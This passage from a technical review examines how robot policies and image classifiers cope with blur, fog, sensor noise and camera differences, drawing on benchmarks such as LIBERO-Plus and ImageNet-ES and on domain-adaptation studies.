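| Gaussian blur | Lens out of focus | Spread 1 | Spread 10 |
| Zoom blur | Fast zoom during the exposure | Enlargement up to 1.11 | Enlargement up to 1.56 |
| Fog | Haze in the air | Density 0.5 | Density 5.0 |
| Glass blur | View through textured glass | Pixels move by 1 | Pixels move by 5 |

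None of these five operations adds random variation to the pixel values, so the category contains no sensor noise in the usual sense. All five also appear in ImageNet-C or in the extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning, where they count as blur and weather. Blur is in one respect the opposite of sensor noise, because it removes fine grain by averaging neighbouring pixels.

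Later papers have kept the name. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, calls the category "sensor-induced image noise". The score measures only tolerance of blur and fog, but a reader could easily take a high score to mean that a policy is ready for a dark warehouse. Tolerance of blur and fog is poor evidence of tolerance of noise, since the noise training that Yin and colleagues tested helped little against blur and reduced accuracy in fog.

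The benchmark's "difficulty levels" can also mislead, because they run from 1 to 5 like the severities of ImageNet-C. Fei and colleagues assigned them by counting how many of four policies solved each task, from level 1 for tasks that all four solved to level 5 for tasks that none did. Success for those four policies therefore has to fall as the level rises, and this decline does not show how success changes as the blur gets stronger.

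### Why some policies lost so much more

OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT come from the same pretrained model, but under blur and fog OpenVLA-OFT kept 79 per cent of its original success and OpenVLA kept 25 per cent. Earlier exposure to varied images can't explain this difference, because both models had it.

A second camera is part of the explanation. OpenVLA uses only a fixed camera at a distance, while OpenVLA-OFT also uses one on the robot's wrist. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist view. Removing it lowered success on the original tasks by only 1.8 points, but increased the loss in the noise category from 20.4 to 43.9 points. Tests on clean images alone would therefore have given developers little reason to add the second camera.

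In a further experiment, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell almost to zero when they blacked out every image, but three policies still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of attempts when they blacked out only the distant view and left the wrist view. The wrist camera shows the object at close range, where it fills more of the picture, so a blur of a given width removes less of it. This would explain the wrist view's benefit, but the black-frame experiment concerned lighting and did not test that explanation.

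Even without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT kept 54 per cent of its success, about twice the share that OpenVLA kept. The two policies still differ in how they produce movements. OpenVLA divides each component of a movement into 256 steps and picks a step for each component in turn, whereas OpenVLA-OFT predicts all the movements at once as continuous numbers. They also differ in their fine-tuning, and the study does not separate the effects of these differences.

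Fei and colleagues credit varied training data for the relative robustness of pi-0 and pi-0-FAST. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because these policies also differ from the others in architecture.

Task length alone does not predict how much performance a model loses under noise, even though longer tasks give errors more time to accumulate. In the noise category, pi-0 succeeded in 90.9 per cent of Spatial tasks and 64.4 per cent of Long ones, and OpenVLA-OFT showed a similar difference. UniVLA did better on Long tasks (25.4 per cent) than on Spatial ones (15.7 per cent).

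### Training on altered demonstrations

Fei and colleagues also tried to fix the weakness. They replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in altered scenes and kept the attempts that still succeeded, which gave them more than 20,000 new demonstrations. About 4,000 of these had images degraded with different settings from those used in the test. They then continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on the whole collection.

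Success in the noise category rose from 78.6 to 89.3 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from two of the four groups of tasks, Goal (65.7 to 93.4 per cent) and Long (69.9 to 80.6 per cent). Success under new camera viewpoints rose much more, from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent.

Training on degraded images may not account for all of the 10.7-point gain on noise. Success under new starting positions also rose, by 8.6 points, even though the new demonstrations did not vary the robot's starting position. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from the additional training in general or from other kinds of variety. Training a second copy of the policy for equally long on clean demonstrations would have separated these effects. The 37-point gain on viewpoint is far too large to explain this way.

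As far as the supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* describes them, the test images also had the same kinds of degradation as the training images, only at different strengths. The result therefore doesn't show whether the policy became any better at handling grain, compression or a dirty lens.

### Scores in 2026

Newer policies reach similar scores without training on altered scenes. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy called ABot-M0 on the standard LIBERO demonstrations and tested it on all 10,030 variants. The policy succeeded in 1,444 of the 1,601 noise tasks, or 90.19 per cent. It attempted each task once, so the sampling error is about 1.5 points either way. The result comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

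*Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) describes GAM, a policy built on a network that estimates a scene's 3D shape from ordinary images. GAM scored 95.3 per cent in the noise category. The paper lists the image alterations used during LIBERO training as cropping, slight rotation, colour changes and light JPEG compression, with no blur or fog.

*ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.4 per cent for a world-action model, which learns to predict upcoming video as well as movements. The paper's figures warrant some caution because its overall LIBERO-Plus score of 87.8 per cent doesn't match its scores for the seven categories, which average about 82.8 per cent when weighted by number of tasks.

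The best controlled comparison comes from Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*. They ran several policies on one fixed sample of 1,506 tasks, of which 258 were in the noise category, judging by the percentages. The table combines these results:

| Policy | Reported by | Original tasks | Noise | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-M0 | Ma and colleagues | 96.8% | 90.2% | 65.7% |
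| GAM | *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* | 97.6% | 95.3% | 83.1% |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 96.4% | 60.9% |
| FastWAM | Yu and colleagues | 97.0% | 39.9% | 24.2% |
| ImageWAM | Yu and colleagues | 92.9% | 68.6% | 57.9% |
| JAM (image-editing network) | Yu and colleagues | 96.8% | 91.9% | 83.8% |
| JAM (vision-language network) | Yu and colleagues | 96.6% | 94.2% | 80.8% |

FastWAM, also from 2026, succeeds in 97 per cent of the original tasks but fails in most of the noise tasks, so a recent design alone does not make a policy robust to noise.

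ImageWAM and the first version of JAM use the same architecture when deployed, and they had the same demonstrations and the same amount of training. ImageWAM learns to generate a picture of the scene a moment later, and JAM learns to predict how a fixed network would summarize that picture. This change raised success under blur and fog from 68.6 to 91.9 per cent without adding degraded images to the training data. One possible reason is that generating a picture rewards attention to fine detail, which blur destroys, while predicting a summary does not. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

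The benefit also depends on the network. The same change in FastWAM's training raised its score only from 39.9 to 52.7 per cent. With the vision-language network, a policy trained without future prediction already scored 93.0 per cent, and adding the prediction task produced three more successes out of 258.

*Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* reports a test that removed both GAM's earlier training on robot recordings and its prediction of future scenes. Success on the original Object tasks fell from 99.6 to 93.6 per cent. The drop was more than six times as large on altered versions of those tasks, covering all seven kinds of change, where success fell from 89.7 to 50.0 per cent.

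Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. The policy pi-0.5 scored 86.7 per cent in the noise category when the GAM team ran it, 89.7 per cent in the comparison in *ΔWAM*, and 93.5 per cent in the tests by Li and colleagues. These gaps are larger than the differences between several of the best policies. They may come from different trained versions of pi-0.5 or from details of the evaluation.

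High scores on LIBERO-Plus also do not fully transfer to other tasks. *ΔWAM* includes results on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven kinds of change to simulated two-armed robots. In the noise category, ΔWAM's success rate fell from 92.2 to 78.8 per cent and FastWAM's from 91.2 to 76.4 per cent. FastWAM's loss was about 15 points, compared with about 60 on LIBERO-Plus. Sensitivity to degraded images thus depends on the tasks and training data as well as the policy's design.

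### Why a new viewpoint is now harder

In every row of the last table, success is lower under a new viewpoint than in the noise category, by 35 points for ΔWAM. Blur makes an object's outline vague but leaves its centre in the same place in the picture, so a policy that has learned which movement goes with which position can still act correctly. Moving the camera changes the position, apparent size and angle of everything in view, so the movements the policy learned take the arm to the wrong place even if the image is sharp.

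Other results from Fei and colleagues support this account. Several policies lost little performance when extra objects appeared in the scene, but much more when the target object moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had partly memorised where objects would be.

Li and colleagues examined where in the network the viewpoint problem arises. A VLA policy first turns the picture into features, and later layers choose the movements. Li and colleagues froze the whole of pi-0.5 and inserted one adjustment between these two parts:

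F′ = (1 + γ) × F + β

Here F is a list of 2,048 features for one patch of the picture, and γ and β each contain 2,048 adjustable numbers, or 4,096 in total. The adjustment scales and shifts each feature in the same way for every patch of every picture. Training used one demonstration per task from the new viewpoints.

The adjustment raised success under new viewpoints from 48.5 to 87.1 per cent. A change this small could hardly teach a policy how to grasp objects, so the later layers must already have been capable of the task but receiving features in an unfamiliar form. Under noise, the same adjustment raised success only from 93.5 to 93.6 per cent, because success was already high. The viewpoints in this test came from a different source than those in LIBERO-Plus, so the 48.5 per cent is not comparable with the scores in the table.

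Part of the difference between viewpoint and noise scores also reflects the settings that researchers chose. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera by up to 75 degrees around the scene and up to twice as far away. No common scale relates this to a blur of a given width, and a strong enough blur would defeat any policy. Viewpoint scores are also less stable. The published viewpoint score for pi-0 is 13.8 per cent, but a rerun listed in *ΔWAM* gave 61.0 per cent, while the noise score rose only from 79.0 to 80.1 per cent. Viewpoint is the harder shift within the ranges of this benchmark, but that is weak evidence about which shift matters more for a robot with a fixed camera in a dark workshop.

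### Translating images back to the simulator's style

All the remedies so far change the policy. In *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Truong, Chernova and Batra (2020) instead changed the images and left the part that interprets them as it was. Their robot, which has to drive to a given point in an unfamiliar building, learned in a clean simulator. A version of the simulator with noise in the camera images and the robot's movements stood in for the real world.

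A translation network converts each noisy image into one that looks like a product of the clean simulator, and the policy receives the converted image. Training such a network would be simple with pairs of noisy and clean pictures of the same view, but a real robot cannot supply them. The method therefore learns from two unpaired collections. One network, G, converts noisy pictures x to the clean style, and another, H, converts clean pictures y to the noisy style. Two further networks try to distinguish converted pictures from genuine ones, which forces the conversions to look right. A final term keeps the content in place:

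L = |H(G(x)) − x| + |G(H(y)) − y|

The term is small when converting an image to the other domain and back gives nearly the same image. Without it, G could turn every image of a noisy corridor into the same convincing image of a clean kitchen.

Random noise fits this scheme poorly. Many noisy images correspond to one clean image, so H can't restore the original grain unless G has hidden a trace of it in the clean-looking image. Training may therefore produce imperfect reconstructions or hidden patterns that a policy could react to. The two networks can also add or remove an object that is more common in one collection than in the other, which would be dangerous for a moving robot.

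"Bi-directional" in the title refers to a second correction, in which the simulator learns to imitate the robot's noisy movements and the policy then trains in this improved simulator. With 5,000 recorded steps from the noisy environment, the combined method matched a policy fine-tuned on about 600,000. This large reduction in data comes from both corrections together, so it does not measure the effect of image translation alone. The noisy environment was itself a simulation, with noise that Truong and colleagues had specified, so the result shows that the method can undo a known kind of degradation.

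### Galaxy images with a tenth of the exposure

In one example from astronomy, the degradation is actual sensor noise. *DeepAdversaries* (Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to classify simulated galaxies as spiral, elliptical or merging. The images imitate those from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, whose survey photographs the same sky repeatedly for ten years. Combining ten years of exposures gives a much cleaner image than combining one year's.

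The gain in quality follows from the statistics of photons. Suppose that a pixel collects S electrons a year from a galaxy and B from the glow of the night sky. After t years the signal is St. The sky's average brightness can be subtracted, but its random variation remains, so the noise is the square root of the total count:

SNR = St / √(St + Bt) = √t × S / √(S + B)

With S = 100 and B = 900 per year, the signal-to-noise ratio is 100/√1,000, or 3.2, after one year and 1,000/√10,000, or 10, after ten years. Reducing the total exposure tenfold therefore lowers the ratio by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Read noise does not change this factor if every exposure adds the same amount, because its variance also grows in proportion to the number of exposures.

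The network, trained on ten-year images, correctly classified 72 per cent of ten-year test images but only 43 per cent of the noisier one-year images. Random guessing among three equally common classes would be right 33 per cent of the time, so the network lost most of its advantage over guessing. This matters because a real survey produces its one-year images first.

### Domain adaptation by maximum mean discrepancy

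Ćiprijanović and colleagues then used domain adaptation, which trains a network to represent two kinds of image alike. They trained the network on ten-year images with class labels and one-year images without them. Without labels, classification errors on the one-year images could not be used in training, but the network could still learn to produce similar features for both kinds.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far two collections of features are from being alike. Let a be the features of a ten-year picture and b those of a one-year picture. The calculation starts with a similarity between any two lists of features u and v, commonly

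k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2h²)

This equals 1 if the two lists are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width h decides what counts as far apart. The next step is to average the similarity over pairs of ten-year pictures, over pairs of one-year pictures, and over mixed pairs. The penalty is

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

If noise has moved the one-year features to a separate region, mixed pairs are less similar than pairs within each collection, so the result is positive. If the two collections have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With the similarity given here, a result of zero for large collections also means that the whole distributions match, including their spread and shape.

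Suppose, for example, that each picture has a single feature, equal to 0 for every ten-year picture and 2 for every one-year picture, and that h = 1. Two pictures from the same collection have a similarity of 1. Two from different collections have a similarity of exp(−2), or about 0.14, so the penalty is 1 + 1 − 2 exp(−2) = 1.73. If training moves the one-year feature to 0.5, the similarity between collections rises to 0.88 and the penalty falls to 0.24.

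The network minimises the total

L = classification error on ten-year pictures + λ × MMD²

where λ sets the importance of the penalty. The first term prevents the trivial solution of giving every picture the same features, since the network could then no longer tell the classes apart.

| Training | Ten-year pictures | One-year pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Without domain adaptation | 72% | 43% |
| With domain adaptation | 82% | 66% |

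Accuracy rose by 23 points on noisy images and by 10 points on clean ones, so the penalty, or the greater variety of training images, evidently helped the network in general. The gap between clean and noisy accuracy narrowed from 29 to 16 points. This 13-point reduction is a better estimate of the gain in noise tolerance than the 23-point rise.

The results come from one random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. Another seed could give noticeably different numbers, and only repeated runs would show how different. The 23-point increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the 10-point gain on clean images is less certain.

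The training data also included unlabelled one-year images, which made the test easier than one with an unexpected kind of noise. This approach suits telescopes because their exposure times are known in advance and they produce many unlabelled images. It is less suited to a robot that moves from a bright corridor into a dark cellar, because no such set of images has been prepared for it.

MMD compares the collections as wholes and ignores the classes, so the penalty could reach zero even if the features of noisy spirals matched those of clean ellipticals. A second problem, which tests on balanced simulated sets do not reveal, arises when class proportions differ between the collections. If mergers make up a third of the simulated images and a twentieth of the real ones, matching the distributions exactly would force the network to represent some ordinary galaxies as mergers.

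### From simulated noise to a working system

A simulated test, like a test with computed corruptions, can show that the degradation caused a failure. That is enough to reject a policy such as UniVLA where the lens may fog up, and to justify a second camera. Predicting a failure rate from a simulated score is much harder, partly because real degradations usually occur together. In a dim room, the colours change, sensor noise rises, and a longer exposure adds motion blur.

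Fei and colleagues measured such combinations with OpenVLA-OFT, using 2,000 attempts for each. If two changes did independent damage, success under both would be the product of the separate success rates, divided by the original rate of 97.1 per cent. The table compares this prediction with the measured success when the noise category, which alone gave 71.5 per cent, occurred together with another change:

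| Second change | Second change alone | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 85.8% | 63% | 51.1% |
| Lighting | 82.1% | 60% | 54.0% |
| Object layout | 71.8% | 53% | 44.6% |
| Camera viewpoint | 57.3% | 42% | 36.7% |
| Starting position | 39.1% | 29% | 22.2% |

A developer who tests one degradation at a time and multiplies the results will overestimate success when degradations occur together. In all five cases, measured success is 5 to 12 points lower than this estimate. Blur may hide the cues that a policy would otherwise use to cope with a new background.

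The simulated degradation must also resemble what the camera will produce. This is a reasonable assumption for the galaxy pictures, because photon statistics are well understood and a survey plans its exposures. It does not hold for the robot policies, because the benchmark most papers use contains no random pixel noise. The benchmark's settings, like those of ImageNet-C, also do not correspond to any particular light level or camera. Tests of simulation-trained models on real photographs, which a later section covers, are needed to fill this gap in the evidence.

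The supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* reports one small experiment with a physical robot that picks up cookies. The robot succeeded in 66.7 per cent of attempts under normal conditions and in 60, 40 and 0 per cent at three increasing levels of image noise. Success also fell as noise increased in the simulation. However, the scores under noise are all multiples of 20, which suggests five attempts at each level, so the difference between 60 and 40 per cent may be a single attempt.

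## Tests with real cameras and records from systems in use

Rendered street scenes are popular for training car detectors because the game engine that draws each car also provides its exact position, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand. But the trained detector still has to work on real photographs. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, measured how much it helps to add some of a camera's flaws to the rendered pictures before training.

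### Camera effects added to rendered streets

Their program alters each picture in five steps, roughly in the order in which a camera would:

1. Chromatic aberration: a lens bends colours by slightly different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes along edges. The program rescales the green channel slightly and shifts all three channels.
2. Blur: a Gaussian filter imitates a lens that is out of focus.
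3. Exposure: an S-shaped curve brightens or darkens the picture.
4. Noise: the program adds one part that grows with brightness and one that does not, and allows for the grid of colour filters on the sensor.
5. Colour cast: a shift in colour balance imitates the camera's own colour correction.

The exposure step discards information, as a real overexposed photograph does. It uses the formula

I = 255 / (1 + exp(−A·S))

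where I is the pixel value, S stands for the incoming light and A sets the contrast. The program works out S from the existing pixel, adds a shift ΔS and converts back. With A = 0.85 and ΔS = 1.2, pixel values of 230 and 250 become about 245 and 253. A difference of 20 steps in a bright sky shrinks to 8, and rounding then destroys some of the detail.

Carlson and colleagues trained a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on two collections of rendered images. Virtual KITTI imitates the streets in KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car in Germany, and the other collection comes from the game Grand Theft Auto (GTA). They tested every detector on 1,480 real KITTI photographs and scored it by average precision for cars, out of 100, which is higher when the detector finds more of the cars with fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes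 is at least half of the area they cover together.

| Training pictures | Virtual KITTI | GTA |
|---|---|---|
| 2,975 clean | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| 2,975 with camera effects | 61.9 | 51.2 |
| About 21,000 clean | 58.3 | 49.8 |
| About 21,000 with Gaussian noise only | 57.0 | 52.0 |
| About 21,000 with camera effects | 62.5 | 55.9 |

Camera effects raised the score in every comparison, and training on 2,975 altered pictures gave a higher score than training on 21,000 clean ones. Plain Gaussian noise raised the score with one collection and lowered it with the other. A detector trained on about 6,000 real KITTI photographs scored 82.2. On the full collections, the five effects together therefore closed a little under a fifth of the gap between training on rendered pictures and training on real ones. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from the scenes themselves.

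The gains may be slightly overstated. Carlson and colleagues chose the range of each effect partly by detection performance, apparently on the same real photographs they used for the final test. They also trained on clean and altered pictures together, which doubled the number of training steps in each pass through the data.

To see which effects mattered, they trained more detectors on the smaller collections, each made by adding a single effect to clean pictures. They call this an ablation study, though the term usually means removing parts from a complete system.

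| Effect used alone | Gain, Virtual KITTI | Gain, GTA |
|---|---|---|
| Chromatic aberration | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Blur | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Exposure | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Sensor noise | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Colour cast | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| All five together | 7.3 | 4.4 |

On Virtual KITTI, the gains from the five effects used separately add up to 22.4 points, three times the gain from using all five together, so their benefits largely overlap. Perhaps any of the effects stops the detector from relying on the crisp edges of rendered cars, or the extra training steps account for part of each gain. Training a detector on two copies of the clean pictures would have distinguished between these explanations. The results do show that noise alone can help on real photographs, but not how much the combined gain would shrink if noise were left out.

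Real training photographs benefited less. Adding all five effects to 2,975 photographs from Cityscapes raised the score on KITTI from 62.7 to 64.9. Noise alone added only 0.1 points, and a colour cast alone added 1.5. The larger gain from the colour cast makes sense because the two collections differ visibly in colour.

### Learning the settings from real photographs

A weakness of random settings is that someone has to choose the ranges. A follow-up paper, *Sensor Transfer* (Carlson, Skinner and colleagues, 2018), instead uses small neural networks to set the values by comparing altered renders with real photographs. Each effect has its own network, which turns a list of 200 random numbers into settings such as a noise strength or an exposure shift. The program applies all five effects to a rendered picture and passes the result, along with a real photograph, through a fixed image classifier.

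The two pictures show different streets, so comparing them pixel by pixel would be useless. Carlson and colleagues instead compare Gram matrices. If F_a(p) is the response of feature a at position p, the entry for features a and b is

G_ab = Σₚ F_a(p) F_b(p)

A Gram matrix records how strongly two features respond together but not where in the picture they do so. The training error is the squared difference between the two pictures' Gram matrices, summed over the classifier's first ten layers. Every camera effect is a formula with a known gradient, so the algorithm can work backwards from this error to better settings for the effects.

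The method needs real photographs but no labels for them. Carlson and colleagues tested it with 10,000 pictures from GTA, this time of both day and night:

| Training pictures | Tested on KITTI | Tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean GTA pictures | 51.0 | 30.1 |
| With random camera effects | 48.9 | 34.9 |
| With learned camera effects | 52.7 | 35.5 |
| Translated by CycleGAN | 48.8 | 29.3 |

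On Cityscapes, random settings alone accounted for 4.8 of the 5.4 points gained. On KITTI they lowered the score, although the earlier paper had reported a clear gain there with the same ranges. Carlson and colleagues attribute the reversal to the night scenes, because they had chosen the ranges on daytime pictures. Learned settings avoided the loss, but their gain of 1.7 points is modest and appears to come from a single training run. CycleGAN, which redraws whole pictures in the style of another collection, lowered both scores and damaged the layout of the scenes.

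The method probably does not recover the physics of the target camera. For Cityscapes, it put nearly all the noise in the green channel, which is unlikely in a sensor whose pixels share the same electronics. The blur setting did not converge, and Carlson and colleagues suggest that a Gaussian filter is a poor match for real blur. They also suspect that KITTI's blue cast was stronger because its photographs contain so much sky, in which case the learned cast partly reflects the scene rather than the camera. The learned settings also varied little. For KITTI, the exposure shift was 0.082 with a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with a hand-chosen range from −0.6 to 1.2. Training therefore covers little more than one camera condition, which suits a known camera in steady light better than a robot that works from noon until dusk.

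### Which parts of a camera model matter

Simulation is also used to predict how an existing detector will behave in reality. For this purpose, the simulated pictures should cause the same successes and failures as real ones, and more variety is no advantage. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, developed a way to measure this similarity without matched pairs of real and simulated pictures.

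The test case is a small vehicle that detects traffic cones in a laboratory. For each cone, the method collects all real and simulated cones whose labelled surroundings look similar. It scores each of these from 0 to 1 by how well the detector's box overlaps the true one. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated scores, which is the average amount the scores in one group must change to match those in the other. If two real cones score 0.8 and 0.9 and two simulated ones score 0.6 and 0.9, the distance is 0.1. The final measure is the average distance over all cones.

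Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, used this measure to test which parts of a camera model are worth the effort. They changed one feature of the laboratory simulation at a time, including the lights, floor reflections, lens distortion, noise, demosaicking, exposure and white balance. In a second test, they altered GTA street scenes and compared them with Cityscapes, using a segmentation network instead of the cone detector.

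Large changes in shape and colour had the greatest effect. Leaving out lens distortion, which makes cones near the edge of the picture look wider than they should, made a detector trained on real photographs behave much less realistically in the simulator. The real camera had a colour cast, and when the simulated white balance was corrected, the simulated results of a detector trained on those images were the worst predictor of its real performance. Noise and demosaicking had little effect. A neural network that redraws the whole scene with realistic textures brought simulation closest to reality in almost every comparison, which suggests that the virtual objects themselves were the main problem.

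The finding about noise covers only low noise levels. Elmquist and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, about two and a half steps out of 255. Their real photographs, which were taken in good light and, in the street test, also reduced in size, contained less than half a step of noise. The weakest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is eight times as strong as what they added. Since errors can rise steeply with σ, a network unaffected by noise at σ = 0.01 could still fail at σ = 0.1. A developer who simulates a well-lit laboratory can reasonably leave noise until last, but this result does not justify doing so for a dark warehouse.

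### ImageNet photographed again

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) varied the settings of a real camera to make the ImageNet-ES dataset, whereas Carlson, Elmquist and their colleagues varied camera effects only in software. Baek and colleagues displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large television in a dark room and photographed the screen repeatedly with the lamps on and off. They varied the camera's ISO (the amplification of the signal), shutter speed and aperture (the width of the lens opening). The dataset contains 202,000 photographs with known labels, divided into a validation set and a test set made from different originals.

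Because most objects reflect light rather than emit it as a screen does, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, printed the 1,000 test pictures on plastic sheets and photographed them under six lamp arrangements. The resulting set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, contains 192,000 photographs. Both test sets use the same 27 manual settings and include five photographs per scene taken with automatic exposure.

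| Model | Original files | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual average | Prints, automatic | Prints, manual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained with strong augmentation | 87.0% | 53.2% | 61.4% | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2% | 51.8% | 58.3% | 21.8% | 14.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| OpenCLIP (large) | 94.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
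| DINOv2 (large) | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 35.3% |

Accuracy varies more between camera settings for one model than it does between models. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 was right on 79.0 per cent of the screen photographs at the best manual setting and 4.5 per cent at the worst. The best setting also depends on the scene. With a single setting chosen to work well on average across screens and prints, ResNet-50 was right on only 49.5 per cent of the screen photographs.

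Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for most models on the screen, but better for all of them on prints. Baek and colleagues argue that automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures people like, which differ from those that work best for a model. Metering may also have contributed, since a bright screen in a dark room can lead a camera to expose for the darkness and wash out the picture, while an evenly lit print is closer to the scenes metering is designed for. The low automatic score on the screen may therefore be a poor guide to performance in ordinary scenes.

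### How much of the loss is noise

Raising the ISO brightens a photograph and makes its noise more visible. A faster shutter collects fewer photons, which darkens the picture and lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. A narrower aperture does the same and also changes the sharpness. The published averages combine all these effects, and exposure probably has the largest. The ISO settings differ by a factor of up to 64, the shutter times by 250 and the aperture areas by about 10. The brightest combination therefore exposes the picture about 160,000 times as strongly as the darkest, so many of the photographs must be almost black or almost white.

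The datasets allow a better test of noise. A photograph taken at ISO 250, 1/4 s and f/9 is only about 1.2 times as bright as one taken at ISO 16,000, 1/1000 s and f/5, but it is made from about 77 times as much light. If shot noise dominates, its signal-to-noise ratio is nearly nine times as high. Neither the camera nor the picture moves, so the long exposure adds no motion blur, and because the picture is flat, the wider aperture should reduce sharpness only slightly. Unlike an average over 27 settings, the difference in accuracy between these two would be a fair estimate of the effect of real sensor noise after the camera's own processing.

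The photographs also show the pixel grid of a television or the texture of a print, and neither set has depth, moving objects or the shadows that solid objects cast. Part of the drop in performance relative to the original files would therefore remain even with perfect camera settings.

### Computed corruptions compared with real captures

Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways and measured its accuracy on matching parts of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES, so the two kinds of test can be compared directly. The strong augmentation they used combined AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through image-processing networks with altered weights.

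| Fine-tuning pictures | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped and flipped | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With simple colour changes added | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With strong augmentation as well | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropped and flipped, half replaced by camera captures | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Strong augmentation, half replaced by camera captures | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

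Strong augmentation raised scores by 5.7 points on synthetic corruptions but lowered them by 1.3 points on real camera images. Choosing between these networks by their ImageNet-C scores would therefore have favored the one that performed worse on this camera.

The earlier table seems to contradict this, since the ResNet-50 with strong augmentation beat the ordinary one by 11 points on the screen photographs and by about 12 on the prints. But that network was also trained on a much larger dataset, ImageNet-21k, so the augmentation may account for little of the gain. Its full training also included the distortions, while the fine-tuning experiment used only the roughly 1,000 original images behind the validation captures. Heavy distortion may need more data than that to be useful.

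The two kinds of test agree better on whole models. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which learned from web images, did best on the real captures, and such models also lead on ImageNet-C. This fits the correlation of 0.759 that Agnihotri and colleagues found between results on computed corruptions and on real street scenes. A rough ranking of very different models can hold on a real camera even when the gain from one training method does not.

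Training on camera captures raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points without reducing accuracy on clean pictures. The test used different original images and mostly different settings, so the network had not simply memorised its training photographs. But the room, camera and television were the same, and some of the gain may be specific to that television. The effect on ImageNet-C was under one point. Testing on photographs from a second camera would show how much of the gain carries over to other cameras.

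Baek and colleagues also tested whether existing methods could detect the photographs that a model would get wrong. The newest methods did poorly. ViM, which is very good at detecting objects that belong to none of the known classes, accepted many badly exposed photographs that the classifier then got wrong. The oldest method, which uses the model's highest class probability, was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Researchers had designed the newer methods to detect unfamiliar objects, and success on that task does not guarantee that a system will detect a failure in its own camera.

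### Camera traces inside the features

A camera can influence a model even when its pictures look good. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 visual encoders, networks that compute image features for other programs to use. They collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, together with the camera settings stored in each file, and trained a linear classifier to predict those settings from the features alone.

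A classifier could identify a camera's maker from the subject of a photograph, for example if most bird photographs come from cameras with long lenses. Ramos and colleagues therefore blacked out the central 95 per cent of every picture, which left the encoders unable to recognise its content. The classifier still identified the maker more often than the 11 per cent expected by chance among nine makers. Its accuracy exceeded 20 per cent with every encoder trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, and 30 per cent with some of them. It could also detect differences in ISO, exposure and aperture. In a separate experiment with complete pictures, many of these encoders allowed a classifier to identify the degree of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80 per cent of the time.

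Such traces affect the similarity that a program computes between two pictures. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then used each encoder to search for the closest match to one picture in a collection that included the other photograph of the same subject. Every encoder did worse when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the query picture. One encoder found the correct match almost every time when the rest came from the other type, but less than 85 per cent of the time when they came from the same type. When it failed, it evidently ranked a different subject taken with a similar camera above the same subject taken with a different one.

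Compression had a similar effect on classification. Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by its nearest neighbours in a training set. For some encoders, accuracy fell considerably when only pictures of the wrong classes shared the test picture's compression level, and it rose when only pictures of the right class did. Accuracy usually fell only slightly when all the training pictures had one compression level and the test picture had another. Ordinary robustness tests use this last setup, so they would miss most of the problem. The problem arises when the camera is correlated with the class, as it would be if a hospital photographed its healthy patients with one device and its sick patients with another.

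Encoders that learn from unlabelled pictures, such as DINOv2, were the least affected, possibly because their training distorts pictures heavily, unlike that of CLIP and similar models. Adding distortions to the training of a CLIP-style model reduced the traces, which supports this explanation. The study doesn't identify what the traces consist of. Noise is a plausible source of the ISO traces, but sharpening, colour processing and compression also differ between cameras. The results fit the finding of Zaigrajew and colleagues that noise leaves an obvious mark in image features.

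### Crashes in poor visibility

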